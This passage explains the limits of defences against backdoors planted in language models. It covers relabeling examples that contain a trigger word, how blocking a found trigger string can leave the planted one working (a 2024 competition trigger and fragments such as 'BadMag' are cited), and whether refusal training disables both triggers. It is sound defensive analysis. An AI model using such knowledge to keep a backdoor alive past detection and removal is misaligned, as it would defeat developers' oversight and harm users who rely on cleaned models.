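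Adding examples in which "nobody" appears with other labels would be a better response. Starting from the original 1,000 examples, it would take 1,880 new ones to bring contradictions down to a third of the total. This would deal with only one word, and the next search might find another.

A planted backdoor can respond to more than one string, so blocking one may not disable it. In the 2024 competition, for example, the winning team's trigger for one model had no tokens in common with the planted one. If a developer blocked the team's string, it would fail in every later test, but the attacker could still use the planted trigger. Blocking the exact planted trigger might not be enough either, because fragments such as "BadMag" can also work.

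Training the model to refuse requests that contain the found string would go further than blocking the string. If the string and the planted trigger have similar effects inside the model, this training might disable both, as with a dummy backdoor. Otherwise, the model may only learn to tell them apart. The developer can't check which has happened without knowing the planted trigger.
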